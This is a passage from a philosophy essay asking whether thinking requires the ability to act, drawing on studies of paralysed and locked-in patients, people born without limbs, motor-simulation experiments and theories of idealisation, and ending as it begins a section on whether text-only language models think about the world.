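Some researchers had expected that nobody in his condition could do this. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, describe the hypothesis that goal-directed thinking dies out in complete paralysis. On this view, we keep forming plans because plans have effects we want, so the habit of planning should fade if nothing a person wants to do ever has an effect. Birbaumer (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, similarly combines a motor theory of thinking with learning theory to explain why some attempts to communicate with paralysed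 people succeed and others fail.

According to Silvoni and colleagues, one patient could refute the hypothesis if he learned to use a brain implant *after* becoming completely paralysed, without earlier practice on the same system. The man who ordered goulash nearly meets this condition. Controlling the tone was new to him, although he already knew the letter arrangement from a speller he had operated with his eyes. But he had been unable to communicate for only about four months before he first controlled the tone. Silvoni and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating, but they still think that feedback and reward help maintain purposeful communication.

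Longer paralysis might turn out to extinguish thought, but that would show only that thought causally depends on action. Muscles waste away when people don't use them, and no one concludes that exercise is part of what a muscle is. The result would count against the claim that a mature mind can run indefinitely without action, but Fodor never claimed this about human beings.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 45-year-old man with ALS used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. He is not completely locked in. He can still direct his gaze and make some facial movements, and he often mouths words silently. The implant picks up his attempts to speak from a part of the brain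 that controls speech movements, so his case doesn't show whether he could think without any tendency to speak. Another person with late-stage ALS used an implant at home for about seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review.

These cases are less relevant to thinking without acting than they seem. Someone who orders soup through a device is acting, even if no muscle moves. The implants show that the wish for soup, or at least the ability to form such wishes, was already there when the equipment arrived. Both men also remained ready to act. The completely locked-in man used the first working channel he was given to get his head moved and his dinner changed, as we would expect of someone whose dispositions to act had been blocked. His case therefore does not count against (c).

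### Following commands in a scanner

Other patients show no outward sign of understanding. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who, five months after a road accident, met the criteria for a vegetative state, in which people are awake at times but seem unaware of themselves and their surroundings. The researchers scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, activity rose in an area involved in planning movements. Activity rose in areas involved in navigation when they asked her to imagine walking through her house. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

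Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, and separately Daniel Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. The researchers answered in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that additional data and other imaging studies ruled this out, and that the simplest explanation was still that she was aware. Her activity also lasted about half a minute each time, until they told her to rest, and an automatic reaction to a word would probably have faded sooner.

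Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in 353 adults at six centres, using fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), or both. The commands included imagining a game of tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand.

| Condition at the bedside | Patients | Responded to a command on fMRI or EEG |
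|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, such as following things with the eyes, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Observable response to commands, or recovery beyond that | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands at the bedside, 60, or a quarter, apparently followed a command in their heads. That figure shouldn't be applied to all such patients, because the researchers took whoever was available, many had already survived for months, and the rate ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes a separate study that used an optical method to measure blood oxygen through the skull and found covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients without behavioural signs of it.

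Some of the positive results may be mistakes. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published methods on EEG recordings from hundreds of patients who had been given no command. Seven methods seldom found a response, but the other three found one in 14% to 23% of patients. Bodien and colleagues cite one of these three, from 2011, among the methods tried on healthy volunteers before the centres used such techniques on patients. The problem looks fixable, since a corrected version of that method gave false positives in fewer than 1% of new patients and still detected most genuine responses. It also doesn't affect fMRI, which was the only test for 11 of the 60.

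The patients may not all be motionless either. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) describes people who make small deliberate facial movements that doctors at the bedside can miss. Every patient had also moved about and spoken for years before the injury.

More than 60% of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside were false negatives, showing no response on fMRI or EEG. The tests are demanding because a patient must understand an instruction, remember it and keep imagining for some time. A patient who understood every word but had no inclination to comply would produce the same result as one who understood nothing. Because the tests detect thought only when a patient does what is asked, they could never detect a pure reflector that ignored requests, and their failure to find one is not evidence that none exists.

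Lorina Naci and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2014 by showing patients a short Alfred Hitchcock film. In healthy viewers, activity in certain frontal and parietal areas rose and fell together as the plot developed. A man who had been unresponsive for 16 years showed a similar pattern, which suggests that he was following the story. Nobody had asked him to do anything. He may be the closest research has come to a Weather Watcher, though he had once been able to act normally, and we have to infer his thoughts from the similarity between his brain activity and that of people who still can.

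### Movements a person has never been able to make

People born without an ability can't be relying on memories of having used it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of ways to test embodied theories, explains how researchers have used this fact. Suppose that understanding hand movements requires *motor simulation*, or covertly running the motor processes one would use to make them. Then people born without arms and hands should have trouble with tasks that depend on this understanding. If they do as well as everyone else, simulation isn't necessary for those tasks.

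In one such task, people decide whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. They are slower when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own, and many psychologists took this as a sign that people imagine making the movement. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports on a man born without upper limbs who had never felt phantom ones. He was as quick and accurate as the comparison group, and he too was slower with the awkward positions. His delay didn't come from planning hand movements, which casts doubt on using the same delay as evidence of motor simulation in people who do have hands.

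Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that five people born with absent or severely shortened arms did as well as people with typical limbs on tasks such as naming mimed actions and judging how a movement would continue. A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, confirmed that such people recognise mimed hand actions normally. But when the display showed only moving points of light, they recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions. So being able to make a movement may help us recognise it when we can't see it well.

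Studies of other movements have found similar results. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* found that some people with facial paralysis from birth recognise expressions as efficiently as anyone else. The paper notes that they may have compensated by developing unusually good visual skills, so other people may still use simulation. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* found that people who lost the use of their legs later in life through spinal cord injuries recognise the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people do, although earlier studies had found them less sensitive to the sight of bodies in motion.

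These findings count against the view that understanding an action requires simulating it in the matching part of the motor system. They count less against (b), because people born without arms have acted all their lives and lack only certain ways of acting. They walk, talk, and often write or eat with their feet.

Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from infancy, come closer to a general test. Many never crawl or walk, so they can't fetch things or explore a room on their own. Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll (2002) studied toddlers with a form of the disease that prevents walking and found no sign of delayed language. In some aspects of grammar, the toddlers seemed to be ahead of their age. These results would not be expected if children had to move around on their own to learn words for things and places.

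But these toddlers had some use of their hands and could speak, which gave them a powerful way to affect their surroundings. A child who can't reach the milk can ask for it and see what happens. In the most severe form of the disease, children may control little more than their eyes and a few small muscles. There is less evidence about these children, and it is less encouraging. Graziela Polido and colleagues (2017) had them match pairs of pictures on a screen by looking at them, and found that they made more mistakes than healthy children. This might be because they had explored so little, because they had missed ordinary play and schooling, or because of the disease itself, and a small study can't separate these explanations. There are hardly any children who have never moved at all, since foetuses that don't move usually die before birth or soon after it.

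Animal experiments can control experience much more strictly. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a small carousel for three hours a day. In each of the ten pairs, one kitten walked in a harness and its movements pulled the other around in a basket. Both saw nearly the same striped walls, but only the walking kitten's view changed with its own steps.

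The active kittens soon stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided what looked like a steep drop. The passive kittens did none of these things, although their pupils reacted normally to light and their eyes could follow a moving object. After two days of running about in a lit room, they did all three as well.

The tests measured whether the passive kittens could use sight to guide their movements, which unsurprisingly takes practice in moving while looking. The results don't show that the kittens hadn't learned to see. The kittens also weren't inactive, since they walked about freely in the dark between sessions. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that passively moved kittens could learn to avoid the drop if they had something interesting to watch, so boredom may have contributed to the original kittens' poor performance.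 The carousel experiment supports (b) for visually guided behaviour in cats, but it didn't test whether a passive kitten could form a belief about the table.

### Motor systems at work during thought

Other studies examine what the motor system does while people who can move normally are thinking. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. "Courtney handed you the notebook" describes a movement towards the reader, and "You handed Courtney the notebook" describes one away. People answered faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the movement in the sentence. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* notes that this held even for abstract sentences, in which nothing physical changes hands. The finding became one of the best-known pieces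 of evidence that we understand language partly by simulating actions.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) retested the effect in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, after choosing their methods and analysis in advance. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. Eighteen laboratories tested more than a thousand people. None found a reliable effect, and the average effect was close to zero.

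*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, reports that the results from almost every laboratory form two clusters, one in which matching movements were faster and another in which they were slower. An average of zero could therefore hide two opposite effects. The procedure was also complicated, since people had to listen to each sentence, decide whether to respond at all, and learn the direction of the response from a signal that could change from one trial to the next. These are fair points, but researchers raised them after seeing the results, and researchers running a new experiment would have to predict who will speed up and who will slow down.

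Even a robust effect would be hard to interpret. According to *Sentence-based mental simulations*, sentences like these often end with the words that indicate the direction, such as "to you" or "to Andy". People might connect those last words with a direction just before they move their hand, without simulating what the whole sentence describes.

Brain imaging seemed to offer more direct evidence. Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller (2004) scanned 14 people while they silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each type of word increased activity in motor areas at or near those active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet. But the scans show only a correlation, and fMRI is too slow to show whether the motor activity helps people understand a word or comes after they have understood it.

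To test whether the motor areas contribute anything, researchers can interfere with them. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues applied weak magnetic pulses to the left side of the head while 12 people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Pulses over the arm area sped up responses to arm words compared with leg words, and pulses over the leg area did the reverse. So activity in motor areas can influence how people process words, not just result from it. But people can recognise "kick" as a word without thinking much about kicking, and the faster responses don't show that word processing requires the motor areas. Later stimulation studies have found faster responses, slower ones and no change.

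People with *apraxia*, which usually follows a stroke, have trouble carrying out skilled actions although they aren't paralysed. Gioia Negri and colleagues (2007) tested 37 stroke patients on using objects, imitating gestures, and recognising objects and actions. Patients who were worse at using objects tended to be worse at recognising them, but this might only mean that large strokes damage several abilities at once. Some patients could hardly use objects that they recognised perfectly well, and others showed the opposite pattern. These exceptions are harder to explain if recognising a hammer consists in reactivating the skill of hammering.

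Prinz and Clark could accept the evidence from these patients. They treat a concept as a complex of abilities, and a woman who can't use a hammer but can recognise one, ask for it and warn a child not to touch it still has most of them. Unlike the man who keeps sitting on eggs he wants to preserve, she still acts on what she knows. Her case does show that the most obvious of these abilities, using a hammer, isn't indispensable to the concept.

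Bradford Mahon and Caramazza proposed a different explanation of all the evidence in 2008. On their view, the concept KICK is an abstract representation, and using it sends activity to the motor system, as hearing the name of a dish can make someone's mouth water. This would explain why motor areas respond to action words and why people with apraxia or without limbs can understand actions. It also fits the stimulation results, if activity can also travel from the motor system to the concept.

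They still thought the motor activity was useful, though, because sensory and motor information enriches a concept on particular occasions and connects it with the world. A person who lost this information would be left with an impoverished concept. This makes their view harder to tell apart from moderate forms of grounded cognition. An embodied theorist who says that motor information is one replaceable part of the concept KICK, and a critic who says that it enriches KICK without being part of it, predict nearly the same results. To separate the two views, we would need a way to tell what is part of a concept and what only enriches it, and brain scans can't show that.

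### Why brain areas don't settle what a thought is about

Suppose the next decade of experiments completely favoured grounded cognition. They show that whenever Ana thinks about milk, her motor cortex prepares to lift and pour. If a pulse silences that activity, the thought stops, and it returns when the pulse ends. We would then know that the vehicle of her thought is partly a motor state.

If the concept of milk turned out to be a pattern of activity in motor cortex, Fodor would be surprised, but his causal theory of content would be unharmed, because milk can cause that pattern as reliably as any other. A thought carried by motor cortex need not be about movement, just as a message written in milk can be about pirates.

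If the experiments had instead shown that the motor system is inactive whenever people think, Prinz and Clark would have had to give up an account of how concepts work that they favour. They could have kept their claim about content, because a state outside the motor system can still lead Ana to go to the fridge an hour later.

So a thought's vehicle could be motor while its content is independent of action, or the reverse. To infer one from the other, a theorist needs a further premise about what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Success semantics and teleosemantics offer such premises, and Fodor's causal theory offers a rival one. Imaging studies can't settle which is right because all three are compatible with the same results.

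Evidence about *abilities* is more useful here, because some claims about content predict who will have which concepts. People born without hands name and recognise grasping as well as anyone, so the claim that having the concept GRASP requires being able to grasp with one's hands looks false. Prinz and Clark's more flexible version allows that grasping with a foot, or asking someone else to grasp, could also support the concept. The evidence doesn't rule this version out, but its flexibility also makes it harder to test.

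The completely locked-in patient's tone is also a real example of something like the signal Prinz and Clark describe, whose meaning changes from a finger movement to a cursor movement. Fast firing by cells in an area that normally helps to plan movements came to mean "yes", and slow firing came to mean "no". Silvoni and colleagues remark that nobody knows what he was thinking or imagining when he raised the tone. His family could still read "yes" correctly because the signal's meaning depended on its place in the speller, not on his mental strategy. But, like the chess players' bottle cap, the signal had this role only because people who could already think had agreed on it.

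## Is thinking without action a harmless idealisation?

Every thinker that evolution has produced also acts, but Fodor's account of having a concept leaves this out. Prinz and Clark object that a theory that allows for a thinker that never acts may therefore misdescribe thought as it occurs in nature. We can't use brain scans to find out whether they are right, because their objection is about the content of thoughts, not the physical states that carry that content.

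Stated this way, the objection is too weak. Every evolved thinker also has a body temperature, and nobody objects that Fodor leaves it out. Any theory of thought has to omit nearly everything that is true of thinkers. Prinz and Clark need to show that omitting action is worse than omitting body temperature, and that requires a way to tell when an omission does harm.

### Ways of simplifying

Fodor's account may be an abstraction rather than an idealisation. *Idealization and abstraction* discusses the view that abstraction omits detail, while idealisation involves a deliberate mismatch between a description and the world. For example, "The block weighs two kilograms" omits the block's colour but can still be true, whereas "The block slides without friction" is false of every real block. When Fodor wrote that being able to think about dogs as such is "all there is to concept possession", he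 didn't say or imply that thinkers never act. If he was right, his account is true of Ana as she is, which makes it an abstraction by this standard. The pure reflector comes up only when someone asks what else the account would apply to.

This doesn't vindicate Fodor, since an omission can be as damaging as a falsehood. An omelette recipe that lists only butter, salt and a hot pan may be right about all three, but it leaves out the eggs. And a psychologist who models a mind that perceives and reasons but cannot act *is* idealising, because no known thinker is like that.

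The philosopher Ernan McMullin described the classic kind of idealisation in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). A physicist works out how a body would fall without air, then adds the air back to get closer to a real fall. Bakshi, in a course handout, quotes McMullin's phrase "deliberate simplifying" and his distinction between two forms of it. In *construct* idealisation, the theorist simplifies the model. In *causal* idealisation, an experimenter simplifies the situation itself, for example by polishing a slope. Both forms have been used to separate thinking from action. The pure reflector is a simplified model, and complete paralysis comes close to a simplified situation, though a paralysed person usually still has dispositions to act.

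Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), and Fodor's inactive thinker could belong to any of them:

- *Galilean* idealisation makes a problem manageable for now. A psychologist would study thinking first and add action later.
- *Minimalist* idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to what we want to explain, with no plan to restore the rest. A theorist would leave out action because it makes no difference to content.
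- *Multiple-models* idealisation uses several models that can't all be accurate, each good for something different, as weather forecasters do. An inactive thinker might be a good model for studying logic and a bad one for studying cookery.

Fodor needs the minimalist reading. If his thinker were a Galilean simplification, adding action back might change what its thoughts are about. If it were one model among several, Prinz and Clark could use a different one without contradicting him, but Fodor claimed to say what having a concept *is*.

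Fodor's willingness to set complications aside has a precedent in linguistics. In a chapter titled *Jerry Fodor* in *A Companion to Analytic Philosophy*, Georges Rey (2001) likens it to Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what speakers know of their language, and *performance*, what they do with it when memory is short or attention wanders. "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale" obeys the rules of English, but few people understand it when they first hear it. A linguist can attribute the difficulty to limited memory without revising the rules. According to Rey, Chomsky was largely concerned with this one set of idealisations, while Fodor thought that psychology needed many, because its laws hold only when nothing interferes.

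We can't defend the idealisation just by calling thinking competence and acting performance. A poor memory limits what a speaker can do with the rules of her language, and if we imagine that limit away, she can do more of what she could already do. Action doesn't limit thought in this way, and Ana wouldn't think about milk any better if she lost the power to fetch it. Linguists can also state the rules of English without mentioning memory, whereas Fodor and his critics disagree about whether we can say what makes a thought a thought about milk without mentioning action.

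### When does an omission do harm?

On the usual view, an idealisation is harmless if it removes only things that make no difference to what we are trying to explain. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes a version of this view from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that idealised models distort only details that "do not matter to the explanatory target".

Friction illustrates the test. A block sliding from rest down a 30-degree slope accelerates at *g*(sin 30° − *μ* cos 30°), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures how much the surfaces grip each other.

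| Slope | *μ* | Time to slide two metres |
|---|---|---|
| Frictionless | 0 | 0.90 seconds |
| Very slippery | 0.02 | 0.92 seconds |
| Rough | 0.5 | 2.47 seconds |

We can't call an idealisation harmless until we know what it is meant to help explain. Ignoring friction makes our prediction about 2% out on the slippery slope and badly wrong on the rough one. But even on the slippery slope, we have to mention friction to explain why the block is very slightly warmer at the bottom than at the top.

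For action there are two obvious candidates, behaviour and content. Behaviour looks like the easy case, since a description of a being that never acts can't explain why Ana walked to the fridge. Fodor certainly wanted to explain such things. On Rey's account, his main concern was to defend everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and he required mental states to be causes because they must ultimately explain action. Rey sketches a very simple version of the kind of mind Fodor had in mind:

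1. The senses turn light and sound into signals, which produce sentences in an inner language.
2. A central system tests candidate sentences against this input and keeps the ones that fit well enough. These are beliefs.
3. A decision system combines beliefs with preferences and selects a description of something to do. This is an intention.
4. The intention causes an action that fits the description.

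A pure reflector could be a mind with only the first two stages. To explain Ana's walk, we would add the other two, as a physicist adds air resistance to a model that left it out. This idealisation is harmless as long as Ana's beliefs keep their contents when we add those stages, so we have to answer the question about content before we can answer the one about behaviour.

When we apply the difference-making test to content, we ask whether the sentence that stage 2 produces still means that there is milk in the fridge once stages 3 and 4 are removed from Ana. Fodor would say yes, because milk still sets off MILK. Success semantics implies that it doesn't, because there are no longer any actions that could succeed or fail. For Millikan, it depends on what such sentences did for Ana's ancestors. We can test whether friction matters by timing the block on different slopes, but we can't determine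 the content of a mental state without relying on some theory of content. The test therefore makes clear that Fodor has to show that removing stages 3 and 4 leaves content unchanged, but it can't establish that it does.

The answer may also vary between mental states. Leaving out action is probably not harmless for an intention to pour the milk, since an intention that couldn't guide anything would be hard to tell from a daydream. It is more likely to be harmless for beliefs, which Fodor's examples are mostly about.

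Some philosophers of science think the test is too strict. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many idealisations distort features that make a difference, and that we often can't divide a model into accurate, explanatory parts and false, harmless ones. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, likewise argues that idealisations needn't be harmless to explain something. For example, physicists explain why water boils at a sharply defined temperature by treating it as if it contained infinitely many molecules, and the mathematics doesn't give a perfectly sharp change for any finite number.

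Fodor could therefore fail the test and still have a useful model. But physicists have good reason to trust the infinite model, because it gives accurate results about real water. No comparable body of results depends on treating thinkers as inactive. Psychologists who study reasoning may ignore what people's hands are doing, but their findings would still hold if people could think only because they can act.

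Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that scientists can justify an idealisation without reversing it completely, by relating it to something somewhat more realistic. In Fodor's case, we might give a pure reflector one small action, such as raising or lowering a tone, and ask whether we would have to redescribe its thoughts. The paralysed man who ordered goulash soup could do about that much, and we have no reason to think that SOUP had come to mean anything different to him. But he reached that point by losing abilities. We would learn more from a being that started with no ability to act and gained one, but there is no such being to study.

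### A heart that never pumps

Fodor can defend himself without any of this by denying that he was describing typical thinkers. An account of what something is needn't mention what usually goes along with it. Gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. Every gold ring was probably worth something to its owner, but a chemist can say correctly what gold is without mentioning its value. If thinking is like gold in this respect, Fodor can likewise leave out the fact that all known thinkers act. Nor would it be an objection that his account covers beings nobody has met, since the chemist's account also covers any gold on planets where it is worth nothing.

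The best reply is that thinking may be more like a heart, in that what typical hearts do is part of the explanation of what an unusual one is. A heart too malformed ever to pump is still a heart, since it belongs to a kind of organ that exists because such organs pumped blood. If similar lumps of muscle had always turned up in animals' chests and none had ever pumped anything, they would not be hearts. So an anatomist could describe the tissue and position of every heart accurately and still leave out what makes them hearts.

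On this reply, a lone pure reflector is possible. Its thoughts could have contents because it would have inherited machinery that guides action in the rest of its kind, even though it never acts on those thoughts. A whole kind of pure reflectors is not possible, because nothing would have given that machinery its function. Claim (d), that only things that can act can think, would be false of individuals but roughly true of kinds.

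The qualifier "roughly" is needed because something can keep its function after it stops being used. Weather Watchers whose ancestors crawled might have inherited thoughts about rain, and a whole population of pure reflectors could likewise have inherited thoughts from ancestors that acted. The reply therefore rules out only a kind of thinker that has never acted in its history.

This is teleosemantics applied to thinkers, so it has the same difficulties as that theory, including Swampman. Rey reports that Fodor once proposed a teleological theory in a widely circulated paper called "Psychosemantics", then rejected all such theories in a book of the same name. In the paper's version, a symbol's content depended on what would cause it under optimal conditions, with the mind working as it was designed to. The main difficulty was that nobody seemed able to say which conditions are optimal without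 already mentioning what the thinker's states are about.

The comparison has another problem. Hearts spread partly because pumping blood helped animals to chase their food. But we don't say that a heart's function is chasing, and mussels have perfectly good hearts although they don't chase food. Similarly, perhaps the function of thinking is to get things right about the world, and getting things right was useful because it helped to guide action. A pure reflector would then be doing what thinking is for, as a mussel's heart does what hearts are for, and would not be malformed.

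Prinz and Clark could answer that natural selection can favour accurate beliefs only through what animals do with them. That is plausible, but selection can also favour pumping only through what animals do with the blood. In both cases a chain of effects ends in survival, and we have to say which effect is *the* function. Millikan and Neander disagree about the frog for much the same reason. Until someone can say why guiding action is the right effect to choose for thought, the heart comparison shows how action *could* be part of what thinking is, but not whether it is.

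### Idle thoughts

Steller's sea cow, a relative of the dugong, died out in the eighteenth century. Ana believes that it ate kelp. She will never feed, hunt or otherwise interact with one, so her belief raises the same difficulty for Prinz and Clark as the thought about the number of dinosaurs.

Fodor has a similar problem, because no sea cow will ever cause her to think SEA COW. He can reply that sea cows *would* cause her to think it if there were any and she learned to recognise them. But if he may appeal to what would happen with live sea cows, so may Prinz and Clark, who can say that she would offer them kelp. Both sides can also appeal to the concept's parts, as Prinz and Clark could with the dinosaurs, so extinct animals don't favour either side.

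A proof about prime numbers is a harder case. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes, and his argument is short:

1. Take any finite list of primes, such as 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.
2. Multiply them together and add one. This gives 30,031.
3. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of them divides it.
4. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so at least one prime is missing from the list. (Here there are two, since 30,031 is 59 times 509.)
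5. The same goes for any other finite list, so no finite list contains all the primes.

A defender of the action-based view could argue that PRIME gets its content from what people can and can't do with collections of things. Twelve pebbles, for example, make a rectangle three wide and four long, but seven can only make a single row. This is a reasonable start, and many children may come to understand primes this way. But Euclid's proof also covers numbers larger than the number of pebbles that will ever exist. Nobody could arrange that many pebbles, so the ability to arrange them can't distinguish PRIME from a concept that applies to the same numbers up to some enormous limit and to different ones after that.

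The defender can say that Ana would sort even those numbers correctly if she had enough pebbles and time. This may be right, but it replaces Ana with an imaginary agent who has unlimited supplies and never dies. If Fodor may not imagine a thinker that never acts, it is unclear why his opponents may imagine one that can do infinitely many things. Ana seems able to sort numbers that would take too many pebbles or too much time because she has a rule for dividing numbers, and she can follow that rule in her head.

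This doesn't help Fodor much, because numbers don't cause anything and so his causal theory has no obvious account of the concept PRIME. Rey says that Fodor put the problem aside, and suspected that an *inferential role* theory, on which a symbol's meaning depends on its inferential relations to other symbols, was plausible only for logical and mathematical symbols. So even Fodor may have had to accept something like concept pragmatism for arithmetic, though only in its minimal form.

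Mathematics can also become useful long after people have understood it. In the 1970s cryptographers began to use large primes to protect messages, so thoughts about primes came to support new actions. If the content of a thought depended on all the actions it supports, Euclid's theorem would have changed its meaning then, but it seems much more natural to say that people found a new use for what they already knew. Prinz and Clark could reply that only certain central actions count, but they would then have to say which ones, and would face Fodor's analyticity argument again.

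### Thinking when nothing is happening

A theory of thinking can't treat idle thoughts as a rare exception to deal with later. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that genuinely conceptual thought requires the ability to recombine representations and entertain the results without directly confronting what they represent. A creature that could represent milk only with milk in front of it wouldn't have the concept MILK in her sense. Ana meets this requirement because she can think about milk at her desk.

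A thought can be independent of present stimuli and still serve action, though. A hungry animal that works out a route to food it can't see is thinking about something absent in order to reach it. The requirement of independence from present stimuli also applies to pure reflectors. A Weather Watcher never acts, but if it could represent rain only while it was raining, it wouldn't have conceptual thoughts about rain.

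Shea also treats this kind of thinking as central. In *Concepts as plug play devices*, Shea (2022) complains that psychologists have mostly studied how people categorise things put in front of them, because participants need something to respond to. He considers it just as important that people use concepts to work out what to do, or what is the case, when no current stimulus has prompted them. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) says that we typically do this "when the world is not pressing", for example while sitting quietly or walking along. He says that we do it both to plan what to do and to discover new facts, and that we use the same tools for both.

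Idle thought may therefore come from the ability to plan. A planner has to consider things that aren't there and actions it may never perform. Once it can do that, not every thought has to serve a plan. Ana can use the ability that lets her plan Saturday's breakfast to wonder what sea cows ate. Evolution need not have favoured this kind of wondering, just as it did not favour playing the piano. An action-based theorist can accept all this and say that action helps explain why we have the general ability. But it would then be much harder to claim that each thought gets its own content from the actions it supports.

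On Shea's account, deliberate thought uses both step-by-step reasoning and simulations in other systems, some of which normally help to control movement. He asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most people can work out what it is doing with its claws, though they have never seen one, probably by using what they know about how bodies move. Shea thinks that reasoning can go beyond the assumptions built into such systems, as it must in a proof about every number. He also considers it premature to build a theory of content before we understand better how conceptual thought works, so his account supports neither Fodor nor Fodor's critics on what gives these thoughts their content.

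### Does thinking count as doing?

Prinz and Clark could reply to the Euclid example that working through a proof is itself something people do. If "doing" includes multiplying in one's head and drawing a conclusion, thoughts about primes support plenty of doing. But the pure reflector can do all of this too, so it is no longer inactive, and Fodor's account no longer leaves out anything the reflector lacks. Prinz and Clark are then left with the claim that concepts depend on inference, which is the minimal pragmatism Fodor began by attacking and makes no reference to bodies.

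If thinking *doesn't* count as doing, the pure reflector is inactive after all, and the objection to Fodor regains its force. But then we need another account of how Ana's proof gets its content, because everything she does that seems to matter to the proof is silent. The content might come from inference, from the way the proof's concepts combine, or from the history of the ability to reason. Whichever of these explains Ana's proof might also explain a pure reflector's, unless it depends on a history that the pure reflector lacks.

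So the answer depends on what counts as "doing" something, and philosophers disagree about whether thinking does. Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, believes that very little of it does. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson allows only two sorts of mental action: willing something, and preparing the mind, for instance by concentrating on a problem, after which we wait for an answer to come. Peacocke, by contrast, also counts deciding, judging, calculating and reasoning as actions.

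If Strawson is right, calling thought a kind of doing won't help Prinz and Clark much, even with Euclid's proof. Ana can set herself to think about the list of primes, but seeing that one must be missing is something that happens to her. A thinker could then be inactive in mind as well as body for most of its life and still reach true conclusions.

Strawson denies that reaching a conclusion is an action, partly because we don't control which conclusion we will reach. Seli replies that this argument requires direct control, which we don't have even over the mental events that Strawson accepts as actions. This requirement also looks too strong for ordinary actions. When Ana turns on the kitchen light, she has no more direct way of doing it than pressing a switch, but turning it on is still her action.

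Strawson also says that thinking doesn't feel active to him. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about thinking may be affecting how it feels. He cites an experiment in which a volunteer and the researchers' accomplice together moved a cursor over a screen of about fifty objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object, and the volunteer heard that object's name through headphones before or after the stop. Volunteers rated a forced stop as more intended when they heard the name just before it than when they heard it half a minute earlier. In another study, people who had read essays against free will showed less of an effect that psychologists associate with feeling in control of one's movements.

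Both experiments concern bodily actions, so they support Seli's suspicion about thinking only indirectly. The suspicion also applies to the feeling of activity. People who believe they direct their own thoughts may feel more in charge of them because of that belief, so this feeling isn't a reliable guide either.

Campbell and Greenberg (2023), in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, offer a way to make the question less important. They examine attempts to use mental agency to explain other things, such as why we are responsible for our beliefs. One explanation is that we choose what to believe, but someone offered half a billion dollars to believe that the United States is still a British colony couldn't do it by an act of will. Another is that believing is active in a weaker sense, because we form beliefs in response to reasons. Campbell and Greenberg suspect that responding to reasons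 then provides the whole explanation, whether or not we call it agency. They don't claim to have refuted every such theory, but they suggest that some states are neither active nor passive and still belong to a person's rational point of view.

The same worry applies to Prinz and Clark's first option. When Ana follows Euclid's proof, she accepts each step because of the ones before it, and would reject a step that didn't follow. This may well help explain why her thoughts are about primes. Calling her reasoning "doing" adds nothing to the explanation, and makes it sound more like fetching milk than it is.

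A compromise view counts silent thinking as doing because it grew out of bodily doing. Children count on their fingers before they count in their heads, and people usually learn long division with a pencil. A proof done in the head could get its content from skills like these. But this evidence is about how people learn to calculate, so it supports claim (b), that a child must act to learn to think. To support claim (c), Prinz and Clark would also have to explain why an adult who has stopped using her fingers still needs them, or the memory of them, for her thought to be about numbers.

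## Do language models that only produce text think about the world?

A language model trained only on text has never counted on its fingers or poured milk, but it can write sensibly about both. Engineers train such a model in two stages. In the first, a neural network (many simple units joined by adjustable connections) receives a vast collection of writing, cut into *tokens* (words or parts of words). It converts each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and calculates how probable every possible next token is. Training then adjusts the connections to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the second stage, the network writes whole answers, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Sometimes people rank the answers, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. For sums and computer code, a program can often check the answer instead.

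Many language models in use in 2026 also take in images or operate software. A model without those abilities is a real system that handles language with no body and none of the usual senses.

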